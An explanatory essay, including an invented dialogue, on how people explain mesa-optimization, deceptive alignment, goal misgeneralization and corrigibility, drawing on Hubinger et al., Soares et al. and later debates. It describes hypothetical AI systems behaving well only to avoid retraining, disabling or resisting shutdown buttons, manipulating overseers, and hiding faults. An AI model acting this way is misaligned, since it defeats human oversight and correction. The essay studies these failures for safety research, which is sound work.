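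The paper illustrates how two objectives can diverge with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its base objective gives it a score of 1 for reaching a door, but an objective that gave it 1 for reaching something red would produce the same scores throughout training. If developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might go to a door, go to the red objects, or wander uselessly. The argument concerns the second case, in which the agent is still good at navigating mazes but goes to the red objects instead of a door.

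### Behaving well to avoid being changed

An agent that goes to red objects isn't hiding anything, and developers who test it with blue doors will find out. Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a worse case, in which a model with a different objective behaves well only so that training won't change it. They propose that three further conditions must hold:

- The model's objective extends past the next time training adjusts it. Otherwise it has no reason to protect that objective, and will pursue it immediately.
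- The model represents the fact that training is selecting it by some base objective, and has some idea what that objective is. Otherwise it sees no point in giving anything up now.
- The model expects the threat of modification to end, because training stops or because of something the model does. Otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" considers separately whether these three conditions are possible and whether they are likely. Someone who explains the four premises and then says "so the AI will pretend to be good" has skipped the conditions.

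For example, an agent runs five times on a grid. The base objective rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can change the agent only after the first run and after the second. If it goes to B in either run, training changes it to go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the last three runs.

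The comparison is therefore three visits against one. Harth's *Inner Alignment* (2020), the "Explain like I'm 12" version, reaches the right conclusion but makes the wrong comparison, three runs after training against two during it. The mistake is easy to miss because both comparisons favor waiting. If there were ten training runs and three afterwards, Harth's comparison would send the agent to B straight away, but by the original reasoning it should still wait, because going to B early gets it only one visit. The sentence may just be loosely worded, and most of Harth's explanation is careful. Still, a learner who repeated it could sound fluent and then get the answer wrong when the numbers changed.

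Harth also says that deceptive alignment is a problem because the model expects to leave training. In the original, that expectation is a condition for deceptive alignment to happen at all, because a model without it has no reason to pretend.

### What makes something a search?

The conversation that begins here and continues under the next three headings is invented. The learner has read the 2019 paper and can recite its premises. The newcomer plans delivery routes for a living.

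She said that a trained model might search for good actions, and he stopped her. "My routing software tries thousands of routes and keeps the shortest," he said. "Is that what your network does?"

"It could be," she said.

"How would I tell? My thermostat gets the room to the right temperature without trying any others."

She said that a thermostat follows a rule, while a search compares options before choosing one. He replied, "Then a program that scores a photo for cat and for dog and picks the higher score is searching, because it compares two options." She told him that two options weren't enough, then realised she didn't know how many would be.

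The learner has the official definition right, but the source is unclear here. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which makes it hard to check whether a given model is one. They do say that image classifiers generally aren't optimizers.

Readers of Scott Alexander's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular explanation of the paper, had trouble at the same point. Alexander wrote that a program for telling cats from dogs is not an optimizer, because it executes learned behaviour like an insect and makes no plans. One reader objected that the program does choose between actions, the outputs "cat" and "dog", and asked what the Go-playing program AlphaGo does so differently. Someone suggested that an optimizer chooses from an enormous set of options. But a language model that writes one letter at a time has only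 26 options at each step, and it can still write anything.

Another forum commenter drew a more useful distinction between systems that remember which actions did well in similar situations and systems that predict the consequences of each action and rank them. On this account, routing software is searching and the photo program isn't, however many labels it has. The learner could have given that answer, though it wouldn't settle cases in between, such as a network that looks one step ahead and otherwise repeats what worked before.

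The thermostat raises a different difficulty. *Selection vs Control*, a response to the paper, proposes splitting the notion of an optimizer into selection and control. Roughly, selection is trying out options and keeping the best, and control is steering a single process as it happens. The post objects that the paper explicitly excludes control, a choice that "isn't obviously right". If the danger is a system that steers the world somewhere bad, it is not clear why only selection should count.

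The version for ten-year-olds, *Mesa-Optimization*, shows how easily a simpler definition can end up describing something else. It counts a system as an optimizer if the system examines a range of possibilities and "behaves in a way that" picks some of them out. This wording is easier to read, but it brings behaviour into a definition that the paper had based entirely on internal structure. A child who asked whether the thermostat is an optimizer would probably get a different answer from the paper's.

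### Where in the network is the objective?

"In my software there's a line that says to minimise total distance," the newcomer said. "Where is that line in yours?"

"In the loss function," she said.

"Isn't that the one the developers wrote? I thought the whole point was that the model might have another one."

She agreed, and said the other optimizer was somewhere in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. "So there's a little program in there that wants something," he said. She said yes, more or less, and called it a little optimizer inside the big network.

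The learner makes two mistakes. The first is about the loss function, which belongs to the base objective because training adjusts the network to reduce it. Once training is over, the model's outputs no longer depend on it. The second is about the mesa-optimizer, which is the network itself, if the network searches, and not a small program or agent inside it.

Other readers have made the same mistake. The paper has a paragraph in bold warning that "mesa-optimizer" does not mean a subsystem or subagent. One of its authors later explained that test readers had constantly made this mistake, even though the team had reworked the terms to prevent it. Alexander said he had made it in his first draft and had been confused about it the first ten times he tried to understand the idea. He corrected a reader by saying that AIs create mesa-optimizers rather than contain them, since developers run a training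 process, get a model, and throw the process away.

That correction can also mislead, because "create" suggests that one AI designs another. A reader in the same discussion thought the argument was about this and concluded, reasonably on that reading, that training a single ordinary network could never produce a mesa-optimizer. The learner could avoid both words by saying that training adjusts a network until it does well, and that the adjusted network may be one that searches.

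Even without these mistakes, she could not have told the newcomer where the objective is, because that question is open. Matthew Barnett raised it in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a post on the paper's definition. In the discussion there, he argued that an objective is explicit only if someone can easily extract it, and predicted that extracting a coherent one from a human brain would be very hard. Another participant asked why an objective encoded in a neural network's connections shouldn't count as explicit. The answer matters in practice because researchers might learn to inspect networks' objectives before anyone uses the model if those objectives are stored in some readable form, but could otherwise spend years looking for a readable objective that doesn't exist.

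Harth draws the objective as a red blob, separate from the model's picture of the world. The diagram makes it easy to follow three ways training might align a model with the base objective. The model could adopt that objective outright, acquire a pointer to its own internal description of it, or pursue it only as a means to something else. But the blob also suggests that researchers know a network stores its objective in one place.

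Harth calls the pointer case "proxy alignment". Hubinger and colleagues call it corrigible alignment, and use "proxy alignment" for a model that pursues some stand-in for the base objective. They class deceptive alignment as a form of proxy alignment. Someone who learned the term from Harth would therefore think it described a well-behaved model, while a reader of the paper would think it described a misaligned one, and the two could talk for quite a while before noticing the difference.

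### "Will differ" or "may differ"?

The learner moved on. "Since nobody chose the model's objective directly, it will differ from the one the developers wrote."

"Will it?" said the newcomer. "We keep drivers on if they deliver a lot of parcels. Some of them only care about the bonus, but I think a couple really do care about the parcels."

She said that nothing guaranteed it. "Fine," he said, "but nothing guarantees the opposite either."

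The learner has overstated the argument, partly because of how her source is worded. How often the objectives would differ is an open question. In its opening pages, the paper calls a mismatch a "possibility" and says nobody knows whether future systems will be dangerous in this way. Later it says that "most" mesa-optimizers that do well on the base objective will be pseudo-aligned, meaning that their objectives match it only on past training data. Alexander writes that we should expect mesa-optimizers "usually" to have different objectives. A learner who reads all this in one afternoon could easily come away thinking that the objectives will always differ.

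"Most" rests partly on counting the objectives that fit the training data equally well, and others have disputed that inference. Hubinger and colleagues also have reasons that don't involve counting, one of which is that stand-in objectives take less computation to use. For example, a child who dislikes pain already has a reason to avoid stubbing its toe. If it cared only about spreading its genes, it would first have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing in twenty years' time.

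Training may also fail to select the right objective even when evidence for it is available. Suppose the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp always comes on ten seconds later. The base objective rewards light. A model whose objective is to press the button will behave identically to one whose objective is to turn on the lamp, so training can't distinguish them by their behaviour. Yet anyone who looked at the timing of the reward could tell that it came from the lamp.

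These are reasons to take a mismatch seriously, but they don't show how likely it is. Developers could try to prevent one by training the model in situations chosen to separate the base objective from its rivals. Hubinger and colleagues think this might work, though they expect it to become very difficult when the base objective is complicated.

Explainers who say "will" or "usually" often rely on evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and ended up with people who use contraception. The paper presents this analogy as evocative but not expected to survive "intense scrutiny". Harth adds that evolution tries random mutations and keeps what works, while training calculates which small change would improve the model. Alexander relies on the analogy more heavily, saying that evolution couldn't have given our ancestors its real objective because a reptile is nowhere near understanding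 what an allele is. That explains the reptile's case, but a model that has read a great deal about machine learning is in a different position. Hubinger and colleagues had also noted that evolution has to specify a brain through DNA, while training sets a network's weights directly.

Harth's explanation of what causes misalignment shows how a correction can help an explainer. Harth wrote in an early draft that misalignment was a problem only if the feedback in training was flawed. A commenter pointed out that training with perfect feedback could still favour a badly misaligned model if the training method was biased towards such models. Harth added a note that misalignment can have other causes. The same commenter wanted to change another sentence, about why it is hard for a model to adopt a complicated objective outright. Harth replied, "I'm hesitant to change #4 before I fully understand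 why." Accepting the better wording immediately would have improved the article but hidden the gap in Harth's understanding.

The learner could simply have told the newcomer that the objectives may differ, and that good training scores are weak evidence of whether they do.

### Does the argument need search at all?

The newcomer had one more question. "Say you open up the network and find thousands of habits that all happen to lead to red things, but no search. Are you relieved?"

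"Yes," said the learner, "because then it isn't an optimizer." She stopped. "No. It would still go to the red things."

"So why did we spend half an hour on search?"

This question is open, and the learner did well to change her mind. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say their concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for that, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

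Barnett argued that a model can be dangerous without meeting the paper's definition of an optimizer. His example was an agent in a maze of keys and chests. A simple network could follow the wall until it sees a key and then move towards the key. It would appear to optimize for keys while only applying a rule, and if keys were a good stand-in for reward during training, it could still go wrong later. He also thought that humans fail the definition, since a person making a decision usually considers three or four options at most and leaves the rest to habit. Yet humans are the paper's main illustration of a mesa-optimizer. If humans are dangerous without meeting the definition, a model could be too.

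Others thought he was asking too much of the definition. One described three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol never thinks about it, though she would walk through an open door. Bob is much like Carol, but he spends about an hour a day planning an escape, so the prison has to treat him like Alice. On this view, the argument needs only a system that searches some of the time.

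One of the paper's authors also replied. He or she was happy to give up the claim that such systems are optimizers, but not the claim that their goals generally differ from the reward. Another participant separated three possibilities:

- the model goes wrong in some arbitrary way
- it goes wrong in a way that makes it reasonable to describe it as having a goal
- it contains an explicit search, an explicit picture of the world and an explicit objective

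That participant worried most about models that act as if they had a goal, and thought the paper led readers to worry about explicit search instead.

Alexander's explanation contains a good answer to the newcomer, although he doesn't present it as one. He imagines a robot that is trained to throw strawberries into a shiny metal bucket but learns instead to throw them at the brightest light. If the robot acts only on reflex, developers can test it beside a streetlight, watch it throw a strawberry at the lamp, and correct it. If it can plan, it may predict the correction and put the strawberry in the bucket until they stop watching. So a model can pursue the wrong thing outside training without doing any search, but it does seem to need some way of predicting consequences to hide this. The learner could have said that half an hour on search was too long for explaining the four premises but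 about right for explaining deceptive alignment.

### Changing the terms

Researchers who noticed that search might be optional began to use other terms, which caused new confusion. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had defined the inner alignment problem as the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and the outer alignment problem as the gap between the base objective and what the developers intended. But people had begun to say "inner alignment" about any model that stayed capable while pursuing the wrong thing. In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Hubinger (2020) tried to settle the terms by keeping "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and calling the broader problem "objective robustness."

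| Term | The failure it describes | Does the model have to search? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner misalignment, in Hubinger's sense | A mesa-optimizer's objective departs from the base objective | Yes |
| Failure of objective robustness | The objective that the model's behaviour suggests departs from the base objective | No |
| Malign generalization | After training, the model does something so bad that complete failure would be better | No, and it need not have a goal |
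| Goal misgeneralization | The model keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal that developers did not intend | No |

The new definitions didn't end the confusion. One reviewer found the concepts interesting but the definitions confusing. The reviewer imagined a well-meaning and seemingly skilled AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. It is hard to say which of Hubinger's terms describes that failure. The reviewer wanted mathematical notation and at least one very simple model in which the terms were precise. Another researcher, commenting on *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, welcomed the definitions but expected no clear divide between failures of a model's skill and failures of its objective, and so preferred a less sharp distinction.

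*Levels of goals and alignment* describes the practical trouble this caused for a newcomer. The learner would hear someone describe an example of inner misalignment and wonder how they had established that a mesa-optimizer was present. Much later it would turn out that they had been talking about different things. The learner's question was a good one, and it felt like confusion only because the speaker had used "inner misalignment" in the broader sense without saying so.

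Short summaries tend to drop the condition without comment. Under a copy of *Inner Alignment*, a reader offered a version for people with very short attention spans, in which inner alignment means making sure that the AI actually optimizes the reward function developers specify. This version is easy to remember, but it leaves out the mesa-optimizer. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger himself described the problem as matching the objective a model might end up pursuing to the loss function, and then introduced the term. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what "mesa" meant, Hubinger said it was a Greek prefix and the opposite of "meta". A learner can look up what a label means, so explaining it doesn't test whether she understands the argument.

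Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the division of alignment into inner and outer problems. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) describes the approach he criticises as a plan to capture what people want very precisely in a loss function, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that. He argues that every step contains either an unnecessary assumption or a serious difficulty that researchers could avoid. If he is right, a learner could define every term in the table correctly and still work on the wrong problem.

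### An agent that ran past the coin

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022). The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a computer game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but often missed the coin and ran on to the end.

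An invented example shows why training had not prevented this. If the coin is at the end of all 100 levels, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end both collect 100 rewards. If developers move the coin in two of the levels, the agent that runs to the end may miss it in both and collect 98. The difference is small, but training can now favor the agent that seeks the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that agents made the mistake less often when a small share of the training levels had the coin in a different place.

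The CoinRun experiment is strong evidence that two objectives can agree throughout training and diverge afterwards. It doesn't show that the agents searched, so presenting them as proven mesa-optimizers goes beyond the evidence. "Run to the right" could be a goal that an agent plans for or a habit that it repeats, and either would take it past the coin. The term "goal misgeneralization" was therefore convenient, because researchers could use it to study the failure without first deciding what an optimizer is.

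More recent work has looked for planning inside networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its developers had not programmed it to plan, but the researchers could tell from its internal activity where it was going to push the boxes, and when they altered that activity, its moves changed accordingly. The same year, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a version of Claude often represented a rhyming word internally before it began the line that would end with it. When they suppressed that representation, the model ended the line differently.

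Both results support the premise that training can produce a model that plans before it acts. The Sokoban agent comes closer to the 2019 definition, because it worked out a sequence of moves and revised it. But it was planning to solve the puzzle, as its developers intended, so the experiment gives no example of a mismatch. Choosing a rhyme in advance is much more limited planning, and it doesn't show that a language model pursues one objective across different tasks. Neither experiment found anything like the line in the newcomer's routing software that minimises total distance.

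## Explaining corrigibility: where the explanation breaks

A newcomer who hears that a powerful AI system might resist correction may well ask why nobody just builds an off switch. In *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced the idea, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) agree that programmers can easily make a simple system stop when someone presses a button. But a system that can reason about the button could disable the shutdown code, block the way to the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build a second system that has no button.

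A learner can explain this much after reading a short summary. Then the newcomer says, "So make it not mind," and the learner has to explain why that is difficult. Researchers have tried it, and their attempts fail in ways that are hard to guess from the newcomer's suggestion.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that takes one action, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It chooses the actions with the highest expected utility, which is the average score weighted by probability. The function $U_N$ is the programmers' first and possibly mistaken attempt to score what they want from normal operation. A second function, $U_S$, scores how well the agent shuts down. The obvious plan is to score the agent by $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and by $U_S$ if somebody does.

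With invented numbers, suppose that carrying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 1, and the programmers press the button half the time. An agent that leaves the button alone expects

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$$

If it disables the button, it gets 10, so it would give up to 4.5 to stop the programmers from switching it off.

The newcomer might suggest a bigger reward for shutting down. If the reward is 30, the agent expects 20 if it leaves the button alone and 30 if it makes sure someone presses it. If it can't reach the button, it may do something alarming to make the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues prove there is always a reward low enough that the agent will try to prevent shutdown and one high enough that it will try to cause it.

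Adding 9 to the payoff for shutting down makes both outcomes worth 10, but only for now. If the agent has some luck and carrying on becomes worth 15, it has a reason to disable the button again. If its prospects fall to 4, it would rather someone pressed it. So Soares and colleagues replace the fixed bonus with a correction that depends on the agent's first action, $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid O \notin \text{Press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid O \in \text{Press}; a_1]$$

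The agent observes $O$ after that action, and $\text{Press}$ is the set of observations in which someone has pressed the button. The agent scores $U_N$ if nobody presses and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if somebody does. In the example, $f$ is $10 - 1 = 9$.

This is a variation on a proposal in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong asked what would change if the AI were indifferent to the detonation.

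Many learners will stop their explanation at "they make it indifferent to the button," because that describes the proposal correctly and sounds like a solution.

### What an indifferent agent won't pay for

Suppose the wiring behind the button is wearing out, and maintaining it would leave the agent 0.1 worse off. If the agent maintains it, carrying on is worth 9.9, and the correction shrinks to 8.9, so shutting down is worth 9.9 too. If it doesn't, it gets 10. The agent has no reason to disable the button, but it also has no reason to give up even 0.1 to maintain it.

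Arbital's wiki page *Utility indifference* lists three things designers want from such an agent. It should not want to prevent anyone from pressing the switch, should not want to cause anyone to press it, and should want to keep the switch working. "Make it indifferent" seems to cover the first two but leaves out the third.

Soares and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the agent writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but this takes a little extra effort. The programmers might try to force the issue by making $U_S$ punish the agent severely if the machines keep running after a shutdown. In invented numbers:

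| What the agent builds | Score if nobody presses | $U_S$ if someone presses | Correction $f$ | Score after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that halt, at a cost of 0.1 | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines that ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The correction offsets the whole punishment, so the agent builds machines that ignore the button. Even a punishment of a million would not change its choice. Whatever the agent does, the correction makes its expected score after a press equal to its expected score without one, so $U_S$ cancels out and only $U_N$ affects its first action. A learner who can explain this cancellation could have predicted both failures.

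The problem is also hard to patch. Soares and colleagues want the agent to pursue its normal utility function, $U_N$, until someone presses the shutdown button, and they want everything it builds to obey the button too. But an agent that cares only about $U_N$ wouldn't put any resources into making its machines obedient. The designers have to decide how much it should put in, and "whatever it takes" is a bad answer because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

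### Pressing the button when the coin lands tails

The agent isn't always indifferent to the button either. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

Once the agent has built the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction then makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent expects 10 with the arm and 5 without it, so it builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

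The agent treats a promise to press the button after bad news as if the promise prevented the bad news. By the same reasoning, it would remove an arm that pressed the button when a coin landed heads. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that the programmers would press it.

Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of reasoning might fix this. The formula uses the agent's expected score given that nobody presses the button, which, with the arm in place, implies that the coin landed heads. If the agent instead considered what would have happened had nobody pressed the button, a coin that landed tails would still be tails, and the agent would gain nothing from the arm. They left the details to later work and thought the problem with the machinery would be harder to solve.

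### Other suggestions from the listener

A newcomer may propose forbidding the agent to interfere. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog suggested making an AI's readiness for shutdown infinitely more important to it than its other purpose. The reader then realized, without help, that the AI could keep the right people in a room with the switch and tamper with their brains so that they never wanted to use it.

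Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deception and manipulation on similar grounds. An agent with the wrong goal still gains if its programmers believe the goal is right, so a penalty gives it a reason to look for ways to influence them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. If a toaster design burns the bread, they say, engineers shouldn't add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They want a system that has no reason to search for ways around its creators, even when the search would probably fail.

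A more basic question is what shutting down means. For a program on one computer, it could mean saving its state and turning off the power. But an agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it dropped control of its cranes at once. If it had to dismantle everything first, parts of it would have to keep running for days. The proofs assume somebody has already written a satisfactory $U_S$, which Soares and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

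The newcomer might also ask where in a modern AI system anyone would add the 9. The learner has no good answer, because developers adjust a network's numbers until it behaves well, and the network contains no score sheet they could edit. Soares and colleagues studied a small formal model and expected the eventual theory of corrigibility to look nothing like it. Their model shows why one natural idea fails for an agent that maximises a known function. A learner who presents the theorems as facts about chatbots has skipped the question of how closely a trained model resembles that agent.

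### What does a corrigible system do about a broken switch?

Even an explainer who handles all of this may mean something different by "corrigible" than her listener does. For example, researchers who all say they want corrigible AI expect different things from a system that notices its off switch is broken.

Under the 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, a corrigible AI should preferably repair a broken shutdown switch, and must at least tend to tell the programmers about it. It should also tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving the programmers, and make sure that any system it builds is corrigible too. A later definition, usually credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, moved repairs into a stronger form of corrigibility that designers might not want, because they might prefer a system that is passive about its own shutdown to one that eagerly helps.

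Paul Christiano uses the word more broadly, for a system that helps keep people informed and in control. He regards honestly telling people what is going on as central to it, so on his account the worst thing the system could do is hide the fault. He also thinks corrigibility is a broad target, because a roughly corrigible system should help people correct what is still wrong with it.

Max Harms, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and makes corrigibility the system's whole purpose. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Such a system would deal with the switch because its purpose is to keep those people in control. It would also carry out ordinary tasks, since doing what those people ask is part of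 empowering them. Harms wants no other top-level goal, because any other could give the system a reason to resist correction.

Harms considers the 2015 paper something of a misstep. In his view, its functions score the state of the world, while corrigibility concerns the relationship between a system and the people in charge of it. So someone who says that nobody has solved corrigibility may not be contradicting someone who calls it a fairly simple idea. The first could mean that no known formula satisfies all the 2015 paper's requirements, and the second that people easily grasp what a cooperative assistant would do. A learner who has read both Harms and the paper and switches between these meanings will sound well informed and may not notice the switch.

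### A minus sign

Harms proposed his approach in 2024. A year later he still thought the target was right, but he had found serious flaws in his case for it, and the worst was in the mathematics. He had tried to define a person's power so that an AI could maximise it. Roughly, people have power if things go better by some set of values when they act on those values than when they act on others. In simplified form:

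$$\text{power} = E_{v,v'}\big[v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\big]$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are two random sets of values, and $f$ is the outcome the AI brings about. The outcome can depend on a person's actual values (the first argument) and on the values their instructions express (the second). The outer $v$ scores that outcome.

Suppose people want either red or blue, with equal probability, and give invented scores of 1 to their own colour, 0 to the other colour and −100 to a ruined world. An obedient AI delivers whichever colour the instructions ask for. When $v$ and $v'$ are the same, the two terms cancel. When they differ, the AI scores $1 - 0 = 1$, so its average is 0.5. A second AI obeys instructions that conflict with what the person actually wants, and ruins the world when the instructions match what the person wants. When $v$ and $v'$ differ, it scores $1 - (-100) = 101$, so its average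 is 50.5.

By this measure, the second AI gives people far more power. But real people mostly ask for what they want, so that AI would ruin the world nearly every time.

Another page, *Utility indifference*, warns against this kind of mistake with the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". It applies the rule to an earlier version of the indifference formula, whose offset also contained a negated utility function. According to Harms, none of the other researchers who had read his work seemed to notice his error, though few had checked the mathematics. He found it himself while working on a toy problem. The idea of "an AI that empowers people" is easy to explain and hard to object to, and neither he nor his readers could have found the flaw by explaining that idea more clearly in words.

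His other two criticisms concern the hope that designers can start with a nearly corrigible system and improve it. He had pictured such a system as a ball rolling into a basin. But a small improvement in corrigibility might require a large change, perhaps even a different architecture, and a large change could knock the ball out. He also came to expect that the signs of trouble would disappear before the underlying problem was fixed. An engineer who silences a grinding engine can drive the car to check whether she has fixed the fault, but running a very powerful AI to check a fix could be fatal.

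Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, had persuaded Harms of the problem with the basin and helped persuade him of the problem with feedback. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Gillen doubts that aiming only for corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt, while Harms still considers this the most plausible way to build one without losing control. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that essentially nobody had tested the proposal and that he was looking for collaborators.

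Around the start of 2026, reviewers of Harms's work still disagreed. One thought the problem with feedback was a criticism of how developers currently train and check AI systems, whatever target they choose, and worried more that obedient AI would concentrate power in too few hands. Another suspected Harms could repair the formula but thought the brittleness was real, because it would be hard to train a system out of a slightly wrong idea of its overseers' power.

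### A challenge to write the account from scratch

*Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky, 2022) challenged alignment researchers and hobbyists to write about corrigibility without a source to follow. Yudkowsky had published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and a popular comment claimed that many other people could have written it. Readers asked why he hadn't challenged those people to do it. He set the corrigibility test in response, though he said that such tests persuade nobody and that he didn't really believe in them. He said other people could easily invent tests around things they found easy, and he would fail many of those.

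He was spending an afternoon writing a passage of about 2,000 words for a shared online novel. In it, the engineers of a fictional world list principles for building an AI that does one limited job without destroying everything. He asked readers to write something better before he published his version a day or so later. He named a few principles, including low impact and myopia, which means caring only about the near future. As far as he knew, he had invented nearly all the existing principles.

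Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wrote a list of fifteen items in about 40 minutes. The AI it described would lose points for affecting distant parts of the world and for every bit of computation. It would be unsure exactly what its task was and unable to tell whether it was in a simulation. Small, fast watchdog programs would monitor it, and a separate system would translate its reasoning for people. One person replied that it was the best list so far. Kulveit estimated that a capable writer using GPT-3 could make it ten times longer in a few hours or days, but he saw no point in doing so.

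Another commenter objected to Kulveit's third item, that the AI should ultimately want to stop existing and that finishing its task should be the simplest way to get there, arguing that a powerful AI might prefer to blow itself up, or to destroy enough that nobody could rebuild it. Someone else defended the item by comparing the AI to a good teacher, who hopes to become unnecessary but doesn't leave before the pupils are ready. The objection resembles the 2015 result that an agent rewarded too highly for shutting down may do harm to get someone to press the button. Kulveit may well have known this, since he was offering partial safeguards to use together, but readers can't tell from a bare list whether its writer knows how each item fails.

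A slower entry, written in about two hours, gives more evidence of understanding. It proposed, among many other things, that an AI should avoid affecting, reasoning about or optimising anything outside a small region of space and time. The writer then noticed that these rules conflict, because a system can't avoid accidentally affecting distant things without thinking about them. The writer suggested that designers choose problems where the conflict doesn't arise, and otherwise have the system stop and report an error. The writer also admitted not knowing what Yudkowsky meant by "corrigibility", or whether the concept was coherent.

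Like this entry, Yudkowsky's own version, *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, says that a system should work with concepts its operators can understand. Yudkowsky adds that it should choose unsurprising solutions, but not the least surprising one, because anything at an extreme may be strange in some other way. People tend to add this kind of qualification after thinking about how a principle could go wrong.

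A year later, another writer spent about three hours on *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* (2023), with Kulveit commenting on a draft. The writer explains that an AI would lose points for mining asteroids because anyone who knew the AI's state could then easily guess the state of the asteroids. In another passage, an AI that wants only 100 paperclips is later described as collecting 100 stamps, perhaps because the writer merged two stock examples. Kulveit said he had written the list in Yudkowsky's frame and wouldn't normally think about the problem that way, so even a successful entry didn't show that its author accepted the approach.

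### Asking what "crisp" means

Christiano found the challenge useful for thinking about corrigibility, but expected the verdict to depend on taste, because participants would disagree about which ideas were interesting. He wanted to know which features of a system, or of the way people produce it, would make it corrigible. He thought a list of principles was the wrong kind of answer, because knowing that a corrigible system shuts down when asked doesn't tell anyone how to build one.

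Christiano then gave his own account, starting with a cleaner who accidentally breaks a valuable vase. The cleaner could tell the owner, tidy up without mentioning it, try feebly to hide the evidence, or buy an identical vase and cover up the swap with elaborate lies. The owner likes each option less than the one before. But if the last one works, the owner notices nothing wrong and gives the cleaner the best rating. Christiano described the same pattern in a system that people want to turn off. If it tries to resist and fails, it gets a bad rating, but if it succeeds, nobody is able to rate it.

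He concluded from this that corrigibility is "crisp". With invented ratings of 8, 6, 2 and 9 for the cleaner's four options, the acceptable behaviour falls into two groups separated by the low-rated third option, and training that rewards high ratings could lead to either.

One reader asked what crispness was. They restated the idea as a pool of low ratings between doing the job and deceiving the person who rates it, but couldn't see how "crisp" differed from "well-defined", or why the pool would keep anyone safe. Christiano answered that he calls a distinction crisp if the two groups are disconnected, so that it doesn't matter exactly where someone draws the line. He added that he should have explained at the start that a system could learn the distinction fairly quickly, since many different lines would separate the groups, and that most of the work would be predicting which actions people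 rate highly.

A second reader pressed the point, noting that the four options lie along a single line while real behaviour can vary in countless ways. The reader asked whether the groups would still be disconnected, or whether a system could get from one to the other by going around the dip, for example through clever philosophical argument.

Christiano replied that he didn't think anyone could write down a mathematical description of behaviour in which they were disconnected, and that if someone could, the problem would probably be solved. He had in mind a difference in why people rate the system highly. In one group, they do so because they understand what it did, and in the other because they don't understand it.

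The two questions changed the explanation. "Crisp" had first sounded like a property of the set of possible behaviours, but by the end it described an intuition about why people approve of them. Christiano's first comment had already warned that he didn't expect the idea to work robustly as a training method. But a learner who had read only that comment could have repeated the vase story fluently and still believed that the two groups were mathematically separate. The two readers found this out by asking what a word meant and then whether the answer held in a less tidy case, without needing a counterargument.

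### Scott Alexander and the favourite colour

Another well-known proposal is to make an AI unsure of what people want, so that it keeps asking. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, works on a version called an assistance game, in which the AI tries to maximise a person's utility function, which it has to infer from what the person does. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI object that this won't make an AI corrigible, an argument they call the problem of fully updated deference. Alexander (2022) explained the dispute to a general audience in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*.

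He imagines an AI that thinks people might want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch, so the AI rules out blue. If it guesses between the other two, it will be right half the time. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they really want, which may match the AI's final goal better than a guess would. CHAI argues that a sufficiently uncertain AI will therefore accept shutdown.

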